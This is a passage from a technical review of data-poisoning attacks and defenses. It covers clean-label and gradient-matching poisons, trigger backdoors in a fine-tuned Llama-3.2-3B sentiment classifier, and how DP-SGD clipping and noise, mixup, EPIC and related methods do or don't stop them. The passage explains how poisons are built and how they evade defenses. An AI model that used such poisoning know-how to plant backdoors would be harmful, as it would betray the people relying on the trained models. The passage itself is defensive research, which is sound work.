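The choice of poisons matters even more for clean-label attacks. In logistic regression with inputs of length 1, the length of an example's gradient is one minus the probability the model assigns to its label. Clipping therefore sharply shortens the gradients of the mislabeled copies but doesn't change the gradient of a clean-label poison that the model already fits well. The benefit in the table is thus evidence about poisons that conflict with what the model has learned. Feature-collision poisons can conflict with it when retraining begins, but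 gradient-matching poisons need not.

### Comparing private models with each other

An earlier and more optimistic result seems to contradict these experiments. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that private training limits what an attacker can gain. Let $J$ be the average value of a non-negative cost that the attacker wants to make small, such as the loss on the target with the attacker's label. If the training method is differentially private with $\delta = 0$ and the attacker changes at most $k$ examples, then

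$$J(\text{poisoned}) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}\, J(\text{clean}).$$

Changing $k$ examples can reduce the cost by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so an attacker must change at least $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\tau$ examples to reduce it by a factor of $\tau$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, halving the cost requires changing at least seven examples.

The protection weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. With Oprea and Jagielski's five poisons, the theorem allows the cost to fall twelvefold at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 22,000-fold at $\varepsilon = 2$. If $\delta$ is above zero, a finite number of changes may bring the cost to zero.

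Ma and colleagues also built attacks on objective perturbation and on output perturbation, which adds noise to the finished model. For classifiers, the attacker could change the features of training examples but not their labels. This differs from the usual clean-label poisoning because the changes were not limited to small perturbations and could move an example to the wrong side of the true boundary. On 317 synthetic points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attacker aiming for a particular model reduced the attack's cost function to 3.43 by changing ten points and to 1.20 by changing all of them. The attacks fell short of the theoretical limit, which may mean the limit is loose or stronger attacks exist.

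Ma and colleagues compare a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data. Oprea and Jagielski compare the private model with an ordinary one. The numerator of vulnerability contains both comparisons:

$$L^{\text{def}}_{\text{pois}} - L_{\text{clean}} = \left(L^{\text{def}}_{\text{pois}} - L^{\text{def}}_{\text{clean}}\right) + \left(L^{\text{def}}_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{clean}}\right).$$

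The theorem addresses the left bracket, which is the harm that poisons do to a private model. The right bracket is the harm that privacy does to the target without any attack.

Suppose ordinary training gives the target a loss of 0.05 on clean data and 0.15 on poisoned data, while private training gives 0.60 and 0.61. The poisons barely affect the private model, as Ma and colleagues would expect. Its vulnerability is still (0.61 − 0.05) / (0.15 − 0.05) = 5.6, because private training alone raises the loss by 0.55. A hospital that must train privately anyway can use the theorem to judge how much a few poisons could add to the loss, but someone choosing a defense against poisoning needs to compare private training with ordinary training.

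### What clipping does to the loss

*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) showed that per-example clipping in generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, is equivalent to ordinary training on a different convex loss. For linear regression, this is the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) shows that the loss becomes linear when the size of the error exceeds the clipping norm divided by the length of the input vector.

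The logistic version works the same way. Let $s$ be the log-odds that the model gives to an example's label, and let the input have length 1. For $C$ below 1, clipping begins at $s_C = \log\frac{1-C}{C}$, and the clipped loss is

$$\ell_C(s) = \begin{cases} \log(1+e^{-s}) & \text{if } s \ge s_C \\ \log(1+e^{-s_C}) + C\,(s_C - s) & \text{if } s < s_C. \end{cases}$$

Clipping changes the loss only for examples whose label has a probability below 90% at $C = 0.1$, or below 60% at $C = 0.4$. For a mislabeled image whose label gets a probability of 1%, clipping at $C = 0.1$ reduces the loss from 4.6 to 0.79 and the size of its gradient with respect to the label's logit from 0.99 to 0.1.

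Below $s_C$ the loss is linear, so a mislabeled example keeps pulling on the model with strength $C$ however badly it fits. Clipping therefore limits the example's influence without removing it. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) describes a similar finding from 2020, that clipping parameter gradients does not effectively counteract mislabeled data because outliers can still influence training. The 2020 work proposed clipping the gradient with respect to the predicted probability instead. This makes the loss almost flat for the worst-fitting examples, so they have almost no influence.

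The changed loss also explains why tight clipping lowers accuracy. At $C = 0.05$, the victim down-weights every image whose label has a probability below 95%, including correctly labeled images that are hard to classify. Song and colleagues found that a clipping norm far below the natural gradient lengths can leave a lasting bias in the solution. *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (2021) reports simulations that support this, in which clipping still led to the right answer in linear regression with symmetric errors but not in logistic regression.

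Other theoretical work treats clipping as a way to estimate the average gradient when some gradients are unreliable. *SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient* (Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues, 2024) shows that several forms of clipping are special cases of estimating the median, which a few extreme values cannot move far. *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (2023) sets the clipping threshold at a quantile of the gradient norms and gives guarantees when fewer than half of the gradients are corrupt.

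These results concern training as a whole, but a targeted attacker needs only one wrong prediction. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) notes that a clipped mean resists arbitrary manipulation of the gradient and examines whether it also prevents arbitrary manipulation of the model. It may not, because if a linear model has more parameters than clean training examples, the clean examples contribute no gradient in some directions, and clipped poisons can push the parameters along those directions unopposed for as long as training lasts.

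### Clipping and noise in larger models

The ablations in larger models use wrong labels or trigger-based backdoors, so they give only indirect evidence about clean-label poisons. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) studies clipping without noise in fine-tuned language models. The training method never computes a gradient. It measures the loss after a small parameter change in a random direction and after the opposite change, then uses the difference to decide how far to step. The victim can clip that difference for each example.

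On SNLI, a task of judging how two sentences relate, per-example clipping raised test accuracy from 80.9% to between 82.6% and 83.0%, while clipping only the batch average reached 81.1% at best. Experiments with artificially wrong labels showed that per-example clipping helped by giving less weight to examples that were hard to fit. Training on only the lowest-loss examples had a similar effect. Down-weighting hard examples would probably miss effective clean-label poisons made by gradient matching, because filtering by loss failed to remove them in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

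Gollapudi and colleagues found that clipping raised the loss even as it improved accuracy, so a loss-based measure such as vulnerability could understate how often clipping preserves the right label. They did not see the same pattern in ordinary gradient training, so their accuracy gain may not carry over to DP-SGD without noise. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) did find a gain in gradient training, where per-example clipping beat both plain SGD with momentum and standard clipping on the CIFAR-100 image dataset.

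Clipping can also hurt training more than noise does. In *Inference and Interference* (2023), training with noise but no clipping reached the same final accuracy as ordinary SGD, at a noise level that would give $\varepsilon = 1$ in DP-SGD. Clipping to length 1 without noise slowed training, and combining the two gave the worst results. Unclipped gradients can be long enough to stand out from the noise, whereas clipped ones may not be. But skipping clipping also leaves the poisons' gradients long.

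Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, varied noise and clipping separately to measure their effects on a backdoor attack. They put a small patch on half of one class's training images and changed the labels. On CIFAR-10 they trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed pre-trained network. With the clipping norm at 1.2, more noise lowered both the attack success rate and accuracy. With the noise multiplier at 5.6, the effect of changing the clipping norm depended on the optimizer and learning rate and was not monotonic. Every sweep of the clipping norm used this heavy noise, so the experiments don't show what clipping does alone.

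Razmi and colleagues' best defense was a different private method, PATE, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and uses their votes to label data for a final model. It worked best when they added no noise, which removed the privacy guarantee, and discarded examples on which too few models agreed. This fits Oprea and Jagielski's argument that a private method can resist poisoning because of a robust component that would work without privacy.

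In a 2019 study of federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, however, noise gave protection beyond that of clipping. Oprea and Jagielski, who cite the study, suggest that noise may affect optimization in some undocumented way, but caution that there were few trials. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) shows why someone might want more than clipping. Clipping to a norm of 0.25 cut the attack success rate from 100% to 40% but greatly reduced accuracy, while looser norms reduced accuracy less but let the attack succeed more often.

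*Amulet* (2025), which presents a library for testing how defenses interact, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, with DP-SGD to classify the sentiment of 67,349 short texts. The attacker inserted a rare string into some texts and gave them the wrong label.

| Poisoned texts | Attack success rate, undefended | With DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 8$ | With DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
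|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Accuracy was about 94% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 88–90% at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 95.8% for a clean model. Going from $\varepsilon = 8$ to $\varepsilon = 1$ takes considerably more noise, but it changed the attack success rate by less than five points. If both settings used the same clipping norm, the extra noise added little protection against the backdoor and lowered accuracy by four to six points. A run with clipping alone would show how much protection the noise adds.

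*Amulet* uses group privacy to explain why the defense weakens with more poisons. Group privacy does weaken as poisons are added, but its guarantee is far too weak to explain the protection. DP-SGD stopped the attack with 67 poisons, yet even with $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the theorem of Ma and colleagues would let that many poisons reduce the attacker's cost by a factor of $e^{67}$, or about $10^{29}$.

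## Tests against gradient-matching poisons in networks trained from scratch

Gradient matching is the attack most likely to get past clipping, because its poisons need neither wrong labels nor large gradients. The little direct evidence on how well it works against clipped and noised training comes mainly from two papers by Geiping and colleagues, who also designed the attack. In both papers, the victim clipped only the average gradient of each batch.

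### The test in *Witches' Brew*

In the first test, Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, with a perturbation bound of 16, and trained 18-layer ResNets on the dataset from scratch. They usually drew ten cases at random, each with a target, a wrong class for it, and 500 training images of that wrong class to alter. They made one poisoned dataset per case and trained eight newly initialized networks on it, so each success rate is an average over 80 networks. They had tuned the attack on separate cases.

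An attack counted as successful only if the finished network gave the target the attacker's label. This criterion is stricter than Hong and colleagues' and suits a defense that reduces accuracy. A network that misclassifies 28% of images, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, gives a target the attacker's label by accident only about 3% of the time. However, a noisy network can assign the target to a third class, which counts as a failed attack even though the network still misclassifies the target.

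Without a defense, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time, and the networks classified about 92% of test images correctly. Adding enough noise to push the success rate below 15% lowered validation accuracy by more than 20 points, to below about 72%. Protecting one target therefore added more than 2,000 errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

Geiping and colleagues gave only this pair of numbers in the text and showed the rest of the trade-off in a plot. They plotted one curve for the ordinary attack and another for an attacker who accounts for the noise when making the poisons, but did not say which curve the pair comes from. If it comes from the second, stopping the ordinary attack would reduce accuracy by less.

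The 15% threshold is also imprecise. It corresponds to 12 of 80 networks, but Xu and colleagues found that networks trained on the same poisons tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where the eight networks trained on each set of poisons always agree, there are only ten independent observations, and the standard error of a 15% rate is about 11 percentage points.

The paper calls strong differential privacy the only existing defense that can partly mitigate the attack. In their conference slides, Geiping and colleagues went further and called the attack robust to defenses based on differential privacy. The paper's wording fits the results better, since the defense cut the attack's success rate from 90% to below 15%, though few victims would accept the resulting loss of accuracy.

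### How the defense differed from DP-SGD

Because the victim clipped only the batch average, the poisons kept their full weight relative to the clean images. Batch-level clipping also removes nearly all of the privacy. With per-example clipping at 1, replacing one image in a batch of 128 changes the average gradient by at most 2/128. With batch-level clipping, the change can be as large as 2, so the victim would need 128 times as much noise to hide it. The experiments therefore test only part of DP-SGD, the noise and the cap on step length.

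Geiping and colleagues made this choice to save computation, since per-example clipping needs a separate gradient for every image. Storing the gradients for a batch of 128 images takes about 5.6 gigabytes for a network with 11 million parameters, roughly half the memory of the graphics cards they used. Training time was probably a greater obstacle. One from-scratch run in their later paper took about 16 minutes, so training 80 networks at each noise level would take about 21 hours. If per-example clipping made training ten times slower, that would rise to about nine days.

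Batch normalization would also have been an obstacle, although Geiping and colleagues do not give it as a reason. Their ResNet uses it to rescale the network's internal signals by their mean and spread across the batch. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that it is incompatible with DP-SGD because it mixes information between images. A poison can shift the batch's mean and spread and so change the gradients of the other 127 images. Clipping still caps each gradient at $C$, but it no longer caps one poison's total effect.

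The usual replacement for batch normalization is group normalization, which splits the channels of an image's internal signals into groups and rescales each group using only that image. Switching to it would have meant changing the network. But *Witches' Brew* includes a plain six-layer network whose description mentions no batch normalization, and gradient matching worked well against it. Per-example clipping could have been tried there without changing the architecture, so batch normalization cannot fully explain the choice.

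In their later paper, Geiping and colleagues credit the batch-level variant to Hong and colleagues. This seems mistaken, since Hong and colleagues describe DP-SGD as clipping and perturbing individual gradients.

### The second test and the strength of the noise

The later paper, *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, repeats the test with the same dataset, network, poison budget and perturbation bound. But Geiping and colleagues ran 20 cases with one network each and started the poison optimization from one random point instead of eight. The undefended success rate was again 90%. They plotted results for training with noise levels from 0.0001 to 0.01 and concluded that noise reduces accuracy far more than their proposed defense does.

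The noise level is probably the standard deviation of the noise added to each entry of the batch-averaged gradient. The table shows what this would imply for a clipping norm of 1, batches of 128, 40 epochs and 11 million parameters. The accuracies in it come from the paper's feature-collision test, in which the victim retrained only the last layer.

| Noise on each entry | Total length of the noise | Equivalent noise multiplier $\sigma$ | Aligned poisons that match one standard deviation, with per-example clipping | Accuracy in the feature-collision test |
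|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.04 | 92.72% |
| 0.001 | 3.3 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 91.26% |
| 0.01 | 33 | 1.28 | 4 | 69.78% |

The clipped batch gradient has a length of at most 1, so at the highest noise level the noise is at least 33 times as long as the gradient. Accuracy falls steeply only between noise levels of 0.001 and 0.01. If the two papers used similar settings, the accuracy loss of more than 20 points in *Witches' Brew* suggests that stopping gradient matching required noise near the top of this range.

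Noise this strong may stop an attack by masking the poisons' effect on the gradients, or by preventing the network from learning its training images well, poisons included. Testing the attack on a network trained without noise and stopped early, at about 70% accuracy, would help separate the two explanations. If the attack also failed there, masking would explain little of the protection.

The mismatch between the attacker's and the victim's training is another possible cause of the lower success rate. The attacker ordinarily makes the poisons on a network trained without noise, but the victim trains with it. Geiping and colleagues, discussing their own defense, point out that almost any change to the victim's training procedure, including a change in learning rate or optimizer settings, weakens an attacker who did not prepare for it. This applies equally to noise, so part of the fall in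 success rate may disappear once the attacker knows how the victim trains.

### What private training costs now

Accuracy under DP-SGD has improved since these tests. *Witches' Brew* reported an accuracy loss of more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 and described private training on ImageNet as even harder. Two years later, *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) reported 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data, at $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, up from a previous best of 71.7%. The network was a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, a ResNet with more channels in each layer.

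Most of the gain came from careful tuning. Mokhtari and colleagues used group normalization, much larger batches, weight standardization (rescaling the weights of each filter), several augmented copies of every image, and a running average of the parameters. Together these changes raised accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images from 50.8% to 79.7%. The same changes gave mixed results on two sets of medical images, so a victim with a different kind of data may gain less.

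DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$ now reaches an accuracy about 11 points below the 92% of an undefended ResNet-18. That gap is roughly half the one Geiping and colleagues reported, but the training adds less noise relative to the influence of a single image, and nobody knows whether that much noise would stop their attack.

The earlier estimate $P^*$, the number of fully aligned poisons that match one standard deviation of the noise, gives some idea. It can also be written as

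$$P^* = \frac{\sigma}{q\sqrt{T}},$$

where $q = B/N$ is the share of the training set in each batch and $T$ is the number of steps. In long training runs, the privacy guarantee depends on almost the same ratio. By a standard approximation, $P^*$ is about 0.6 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and about 3.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ in both cases, whatever the batch size or number of epochs. Better recipes raise the accuracy at a given $\varepsilon$ but leave $P^*$ where it was.

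The noise in the 81.4% network therefore matches less than one fully aligned poison out of the budget of 500 poisons, and the highest noise level in the table matches four. That highest level would have given an $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 2 if the victim had clipped each example.

At that strength, DP-SGD still greatly reduces the accuracy of networks trained from scratch. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026), a July preprint, still treats the 2022 results as the best for DP-SGD from scratch on CIFAR-10 and gives its accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ as 56.4%, which is 36 points below an undefended ResNet-18. The preprint reports 82.96% at the same $\varepsilon$ for its own algorithm. If that result holds up, strong privacy would reduce accuracy much less, but the new algorithm may limit a poison's influence differently from DP-SGD, so its resistance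 to poisons would need separate tests.

The accuracy a victim would lose today therefore depends on which part of DP-SGD stops the attack. If stopping gradient matching requires noise as strong as in Geiping and colleagues' tests, the loss of more than 20 points still stands and may even be too low an estimate. If per-example clipping provides most of the protection, a victim could use far less noise than even $\varepsilon = 8$ requires and might lose less than 11 points.

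On ImageNet, private training gives much higher accuracy when it starts from a pre-trained network. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) cites 39.2% as the accuracy of a network trained privately from scratch without additional data. The paper reached 88.5% at $\varepsilon = 8$ by starting from a network already trained on other images. With the same approach, the 2022 work had reached 86.7% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 83.8% at the much stricter $\varepsilon = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet reached 94.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$ in Mokhtari and colleagues' benchmark, evidently after pre-training on ImageNet. That beats the undefended ResNet-18, although a fair measure of the accuracy lost to private training would compare it with the same pre-trained network fine-tuned without noise.

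These gains are smaller when the new images look unlike the pretraining images. Mokhtari and colleagues measured AUC on EyePACS, a set of retinal scans. AUC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier. A Wide-ResNet pretrained on ImageNet scored 83.6% after ordinary fine-tuning of all its layers, 80.8% with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$, and 69.3% at $\varepsilon = 1$.

### Combinations that remain untested

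The direct evidence on gradient-matching poisons against clipped or noised training dates from 2020 and 2021, and newer tests are hard to find. *Amulet* reports recent language-model experiments with DP-SGD, but they did not test these poisons because the attacker used a trigger and wrong labels.

The most informative missing experiment is per-example clipping on a network with group normalization, with and without noise. It would need its own undefended baseline, because changing the architecture can weaken the attack by itself. In a *Witches' Brew* benchmark with a perturbation bound of 8, poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against other ResNet-18s but only 8% of the time against VGG11, an older design without shortcut connections. The rate against VGG11 rose to 35% when the attacker made the poisons on a mix of architectures that included it. If the victim switched to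 group normalization and the attacker did not, a low success rate could be due to the mismatch rather than clipping.

Tuned large-batch training puts more poisons in each step. A batch of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images contains on average 41 of the 500 poisons, compared with about one in a batch of 128, so the sum of the poisons' gradients should stay closer to the direction the attacker optimized it for. The recommended 16 augmented copies per image could also help the attacker, because the victim averages the copies' gradients before clipping and the attacker has already optimized each poison to work across random crops and flips. However, per-example clipping would limit any poisons with unusually long gradients. The relative size of these effects is unknown.

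Starting from a pre-trained network would recover most of the accuracy lost to clipping and noising, but it does not by itself stop gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues (2021) retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18 and attacked it with a version of gradient matching that minimizes the squared distance between gradients. The attack succeeded in 95% of 20 undefended cases. They used this version because matching only the direction of the gradients works poorly when the victim trains so few parameters.

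Per-example clipping may be more effective when the victim retrains only a single layer than in from-scratch training, because an attack that matches gradient length as well as direction needs at least one long poison gradient. Retraining a single layer also avoids most of the computation needed to get a separate gradient for every image. The experiment would therefore take little compute, and the theory predicts a clear benefit.

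The data used to pre-train a network can also be poisoned. Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of ImageNet's images by at most 8 per pixel, and the attack succeeded against 80% of the ResNet-18 models they trained from scratch on the poisoned data. They also uploaded a version of ImageNet with 0.1% of images altered by at most 32 per pixel to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without showing the customer its architecture. The attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions for the target in all five runs and was the top prediction in one. Clipping and noise during fine-tuning limit only the influence of the new data, so they do not undo a wrong prediction that the base model learned from poisoned images.

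## Benchmark comparisons with other defenses

Clipping and noise reduce accuracy, so they are worth using only if no other defense stops the same poisons while reducing accuracy less. Few papers compare DP-SGD with other defenses on the same poisoned data, and the results of those that do also depend on how often the attack succeeds against an undefended model.

### How the test setup changes an attack's success

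Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt several published attacks in roughly their original settings and then changed one thing at a time. In those original settings, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and Convex Polytope 88%. With SGD and ordinary random crops and flips, which the original experiments had not used, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. Both attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against networks the attacker did not know. When the researchers flipped the target image horizontally, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time.

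Some of the original poisons were also more visibly altered than the term "clean-label" implies. Feature collision had no fixed perturbation bound and made one picture of a cat unrecognizable, while Convex Polytope allowed changes of up to 25.5 per pixel. Every attack was weaker when changes were limited to 8 per pixel.

Stating the poison budget as a percentage of the training set, as is usual, also makes results hard to compare. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the budget at 1%, varied the size of the training set, and found no consistent trend in attack success. The curves for feature collision and Convex Polytope even crossed. For a victim who clips each example's gradient and adds noise, the earlier estimate $P^*$ gives a reason to expect the effect of a 1% budget to depend on dataset size. The number of aligned poisons that match one standard deviation of the noise grows with the square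 root of the dataset size, while a 1% budget grows in proportion to it. With a noise multiplier of 1, 40 epochs and batches of 128, a 1% budget of aligned poisons can push the model by 36 standard deviations of the noise in a dataset of 2,500 images (25 poisons) and by 160 in one of 50,000 (500 poisons).

The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues uses fixed random seeds to choose the target and the images to alter, so every attack is tested on the same cases. The perturbation bound is always 8, and victims use standard augmentation. In the CIFAR-10 transfer test, the victim freezes a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer for 40 epochs on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains a new network for 200 epochs on all 50,000 images, 500 of them poisons. The TinyImageNet tests allow 250 poisons. Each attack success rate is an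 average over 100 cases, or 25 in the from-scratch TinyImageNet test.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, last layer, known network | TinyImageNet, last layer, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
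| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |

All of these victim models train without a defense, so the benchmark has no results for clipped or noised gradients. It helps in judging DP-SGD by showing which attacks succeed when there is no defense.

The from-scratch figures for CIFAR-10 average over three kinds of network, whose results Geiping and colleagues list separately. Against ResNet-18, feature collision and Convex Polytope each succeeded in none of the 100 cases, while gradient matching succeeded in 45% of them with poisons made on one network and in 55% with poisons made on four. Since feature collision failed here without any defense, a perfect score against it with gradient clipping would not show that clipping helps. The 1.33% average is also close to chance, because a network that misclassifies 5–10% of images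 gives a target the attacker's label by accident about 1% of the time.

### Mixing images together

Many of the same researchers tested a cheap alternative. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, defended networks with mixup, a form of data augmentation that trains on averages of several images and their labels:

$$\hat x = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i, \qquad \hat y = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i.$$

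With $k = 4$, a poison's perturbation shrinks to a quarter of its size in the mixed image, and the poison's label makes up a quarter of the mixed label. At a 1% poison budget, the other three images are all clean about 97% of the time. Borgnia and colleagues also tried CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes the labels by area, and MaxUp, which makes several augmented copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

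They tested these methods against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, training ResNet-18 from scratch for 40 epochs with a 1% poisoning budget and a perturbation bound of 16. Without a defense, the attack succeeds about 90% of the time in this setup.

| Augmentation | Success rate, attacker unaware of it | Success rate, attacker prepared for it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way mixup | 45% | 72.73% |
| Cutout (blacking out a patch) | 60% | 81.25% |
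| CutMix | 75% | 60% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5.26% | 20% |

Four-way mixup nearly stopped an attacker who did not expect it but failed more than half the time against one who did. MaxUp held up best. The samples are small, with fewer than the 20 runs Borgnia and colleagues state. A rate of 72.73% corresponds to 8 of 11 runs and 81.25% to 13 of 16, so some runs are probably missing from the averages. CutMix's better result against the prepared attacker could easily be chance.

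Two-way mixup and CutMix each cut feature collision's success rate from 80% to 5% during retraining. They were less effective against Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisons. Its success rate fell from 95% to 70% with mixup and to 50% with CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues ran these attacks in the benchmark's framework and under its constraints, but their undefended rates are about three times the 22% and 33% that the benchmark lists for CIFAR-10, so some part of their setup must have favored the attacker more.

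Borgnia and colleagues explain the protection through differential privacy. If the victim also adds Laplacian noise (random noise with heavier tails than Gaussian) to each mixed image, a theorem in the paper guarantees

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{T}{k\sigma},$$

where $T$ is the number of mixed images and $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, in units where no two images differ by more than 1 in total across all pixels. Noise of scale 16 per pixel, combined with MaxUp, completely stopped the prepared attacker. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 255, so in the theorem's units this noise has a scale of only 0.00002. For 50,000 four-way mixtures, the bound on $\varepsilon$ is then about 600 million, which guarantees nothing. Borgnia and colleagues themselves note that private methods protect better in practice than the theory promises. At these noise levels the protection must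 come from what mixing and noise do to the poisons, and formal privacy has no part in it.

### The DP-SGD baseline in *DP-InstaHide*

Borgnia and colleagues trained with Gaussian gradient noise and a clipping norm of 1. They clipped the batch average because, they say, batch normalization in their ResNet-18 rules out per-example clipping. With noise of 0.01, the gradient matching attack still succeeded 86.25% of the time, compared with 5% under four-way mixup. Among defenses that look for suspicious images, spectral signatures, which removes the images that stand out most along one direction in feature space, left the success rate at 95%. DeepKNN, which compares an image's label with those of its nearest neighbors, left it at 90%. Activation clustering, which splits each class into clusters and discards suspicious ones, reduced it to 30%.

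The 86.25% attack success rate against DP-SGD is hard to reconcile with other tests. Noise of 0.01 lowered accuracy to about 70% when Geiping and colleagues used it in similar networks, and in *Witches' Brew* an accuracy loss of that size came with a success rate below 15%. The appendix to *DP-InstaHide* lists the noise levels as 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.001, so either the last value or the 0.01 in the results may be a misprint. If the victim used 0.001, a success rate of 86% would be expected. The figure could also come from an attacker who prepared for the noise, in which case it isn't comparable to mixup's 5%, which comes from an attacker who didn't prepare for the defense. The figure also cannot be an average of 20 successes and failures, but it does equal 69 out of 80, and *Witches' Brew* used 80 networks per setting.

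Borgnia and colleagues also plotted attack success rate against validation accuracy for a prepared attacker and concluded that augmentation gives a better trade-off than the other defenses. The DP-SGD curve in that plot uses three noise levels at one clipping norm.

### Deleting isolated examples

Yang and colleagues turned their finding about effective poisons, whose gradients drift away from those of their own class, into a defense called EPIC. It works as follows:

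1. Train as usual for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose central examples, called medoids, and group the other images around them by gradient, as in the measurements of isolation. The medoids make up 10–30% of the data.
3. Delete each medoid that has no example but itself.
4. Continue training on the remaining data and repeat the selection every 2 epochs in a 40-epoch run, or every 10 in a 200-epoch run.

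Finding the best set of medoids exactly is computationally infeasible, so EPIC picks them greedily, one at a time. It compares last-layer gradients, which take little more computation than the loss. With more medoids, the clusters are smaller and more examples end up alone in one. EPIC then removes more poisons, but also more unusual clean images.

EPIC can delete an effective poison whose gradient is too short for per-example clipping to change, provided no other gradient in its class lies nearby. However, it would keep a group of similar poisons because they would form a cluster, whereas clipping would limit each of them just as it limits a single poison.

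The theorem that comes with EPIC concerns accuracy. Suppose that deleting examples changes the length of the training gradient by at most $\rho$, that the gradient is never longer than $\nabla_{\max}$, and that half its squared length is always at least $\mu$ times the loss. Then after $t$ steps of gradient descent,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \le (1-\eta\mu)^t\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) + \frac{\rho\,(2\nabla_{\max}-\rho)}{2\mu}.$$

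The first term on the right side of the bound shrinks as it would in training on the full data. The second does not shrink with training, and its size depends on how much the deletions disturb the gradient. The bound does not involve the target, so the evidence that EPIC stops poisons is experimental.

With 30% medoids, the warm-up lasts 30 epochs, so in a 40-epoch run the poisons influence three quarters of training before the first deletion. The attack still succeeded only 1% of the time. One possible reason is that gradient-matching attackers optimize their poisons on a fully trained network, so the poisons may have most of their effect late in training.

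### Training on home-made poisons, noisy images and verified poisons

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately altered inputs, to defend against poisoning. For each batch, the defense treats some images as targets, perturbs others into poisons against them, and trains on both groups with their correct labels, so the network learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons. Making the poisons takes many extra gradient computations per step. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a 40-epoch run took between 1 hour 53 minutes and 2 hours 26 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary training.

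*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) adds noise to the images instead of the gradients. The defense is based on the premise that poisons create small regions of sharply higher training loss, and that a network becomes poisoned by learning to lower the loss there. It smooths these regions with random noise and a perturbation optimized for each image to be as large as possible without spoiling the network's performance. Perturbations optimized for one network also protect other architectures. The paper claims only a very slight loss of generalization. Image noise has an advantage over the gradient noise in DP-SGD because it perturbs far fewer values, about 3,000 for a CIFAR-10 image compared with 11 million for the gradient of an 18-layer ResNet.

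Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that the victim already knows a few of the poisons. An expert inspects a small number of training images and marks each as clean or poisoned. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100 to place similar images close together, then compares every other training image with the inspected ones. Each inspected image $j$ has a mark $g_j$, which is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and an image with features $z$ gets the score

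$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(z, z_j))\, g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(z, z_j))}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ sets how strongly the nearest images dominate. The method fits no parameters to the inspected set, so it can work with very few examples.

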